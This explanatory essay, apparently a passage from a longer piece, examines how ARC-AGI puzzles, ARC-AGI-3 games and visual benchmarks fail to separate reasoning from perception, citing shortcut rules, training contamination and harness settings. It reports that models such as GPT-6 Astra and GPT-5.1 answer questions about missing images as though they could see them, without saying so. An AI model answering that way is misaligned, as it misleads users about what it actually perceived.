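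Beger and colleagues asked each model to state the rule behind its answer, and found that models often gave the right rule but the wrong grid. When o3 worked from pictures with code, it gave the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but the right grid for only 29 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The researchers judged that visual mistakes, such as putting an object one cell out of place, affected between 49 and 77 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes about 80 per cent of the failures on three other sets of visual puzzles to perception.

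When the puzzles were given as numbers, by contrast, the models sometimes used rules that fit the examples but weren't the intended ones. In one puzzle the solver has to delete the highest and lowest objects, and a person wrote roughly that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's, though the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the human rules.

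An unintended rule doesn't clearly count against a model's ability. The colour codes were in its input, and nothing indicated that the designers considered them arbitrary. People might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. But a rule that depends on the colour codes will fail if the codes change, and researchers can test for that without judging how humanlike the rule is.

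In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. The model's average score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so GPT-5.2 was evidently better adapted to digits, although the symbols may also split into tokens less conveniently.

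The ARC Prize Foundation found another sign that models are familiar with ARC puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours for these numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. The foundation thinks that leading models have probably trained on many similar puzzles, on purpose or by accident, which would make a high score weaker evidence of quick learning.

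One remedy is to write new puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 of them on the same 16 ideas and gave them as numbers to models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right, with 83 per cent on puzzles about centres but only 33 per cent on puzzles about counting. On "inside and outside", the idea behind the two boxes, the best model scored 61 per cent. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than a quarter of the puzzles. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are probably a poor guide to what the best systems can do with the same grids.

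### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people:

level score = ( human actions / player's actions )²

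The score has a cap slightly above 1. A player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 0.25 for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 0.01. Later levels count for more.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, the highest of the leading models. People could solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten who tried each one finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

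By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup. ARC Prize also lists November scores of 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but does not say which setup was used.

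GPT-6 Astra received the games as text in both setups, so difficulty seeing them does not explain the 37-point gap between its two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that after each action the model receives the new frame as text. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe the input as a grid of colour numbers.

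The standard and adapted setups differ in memory. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The adapted setup makes the same two changes, while the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

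The ARC Prize Foundation had already argued at launch that perception wasn't the limit. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 per cent with a strategy and tools that researchers had prepared, so it could evidently get what it needed from the numbers in that game. In another game it scored zero with or without that help, so it was unclear whether it had misread the frames or failed to work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra's results have since made it hard to argue that reading the frames is a serious obstacle.

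GPT-6 Astra read the games as digits and took notes on coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, even though the people could see the games.

That result doesn't quite show what a text-only system could do, because GPT-6 Astra also takes images, and training on pictures may have helped it imagine a grid from its numbers. The result also doesn't settle whether the model learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. Counting actions leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, as well as the cost of running it. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't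 claim that the model is an AGI.

### What small children can see

A model that reads grids as numbers can get a perfect score without being able to see, so a test of sight has to use pictures that are hard to put into words.

*BabyVision* (2026) is built on that idea. Babies can follow objects that pass behind other things, and tell depths and shapes apart, before they learn to talk. The test therefore uses visual tasks that young children can do and that need as little language or specialist knowledge as possible. It compares models with children of different ages. A second version lets models answer by drawing, because children can trace a path or complete a pattern with a pencil before they can explain how, and a model may also identify where a line goes but describe it badly.

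*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is a set of 522 tasks that test intuitive judgements about images and videos, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor without standing up. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 53.6 per cent, though it had scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 about a month earlier. The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in far more than whether the model gets pictures, but it fits the pattern in ConceptARC, that a model can excel at spatial puzzles written in digits and still be unreliable at judging what a picture shows.

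### Answering with the picture removed

A system can sometimes answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. The obvious check is to ask the question again without it.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested GPT-6 Astra this way, and the model's score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 per cent. Most of the 6.6 per cent was luck. If the model had reliably solved the same 6.6 per cent of the tasks each time, about 34 would have passed on all three attempts, but only four did. When asked about the musician, it correctly answered that the conductor was too far away, although it had no way to judge the distance.

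Other tests depend less on their pictures. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese exam benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly without the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent expected from guessing. The models tested averaged 51 per cent without the pictures, only 21 points lower than with them. They eliminated unlikely options, used their knowledge of the subject, and guessed. On the Korean benchmark *KMMMU* (2026), removing the image cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45 to 20 per cent.

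A text-only system with the same knowledge could presumably do about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did on the Vietnamese questions, and a careless reader would conclude from its score that it could see. Blind people can also say that a stop sign is red, but nobody takes their answer as a sign that they can see it.

Models may answer questions about a missing image without making clear that they can't see it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on visual questions without the images in two ways. In one, the researchers told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. In the other, they asked the question as if the image were there. GPT-5.1 was more accurate the second way in most categories. The researchers think that it then uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. The instruction to guess might also make a model less careful. Either way, asking a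 model for its best guess can underestimate how much of a visual test it could pass from the text alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tester can combine these checks by giving every question with the picture, with a written equivalent, and with neither. If the model scores almost as well with neither as with the picture, the test doesn't measure sight. If it scores much better with the written version than with the picture, it can do the reasoning but has trouble when the problem is given as an image.

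Models can score lower on images than on text for reasons other than poor vision. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave seven models the same text either as ordinary characters or as an image of the page. With images, the models wrote much shorter answers and often skipped the step-by-step reasoning they did for text. This accounted for much of the gap in scores, and training the models on their text-style reasoning, paired with images, closed the gap. A tester who saw only the two scores might have blamed the models' vision.

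Models also do worse when only part of a question is shown as pictures. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced single words in written questions with matching pictures. Every model lost accuracy, by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and about 20 with more. One of the controls added blank white images to the original text, to check that the drop wasn't caused simply by the presence of an image.

The text and picture versions of a puzzle are rarely exactly the same problem. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark of matched pairs, includes chess positions both as pictures and in a standard written notation. The notation records whether each side may still castle, which nobody can tell for certain from a picture of the board. In the grid puzzles, the text version uses digits for colours. Digits have an order that the coloured squares lack, and Gemini used it.

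Still, the text and picture versions of a grid puzzle match about as closely as two such versions can. The picture contains only cells and colours, so a list of numbers can record all of it. A photograph of a kitchen would need a description, and the writer would have to decide which details mattered, which may be most of the puzzle's difficulty. The feel of a wet wool jumper has no written version, so a tester can only write "a wet wool jumper" and find out what the system has read about them.
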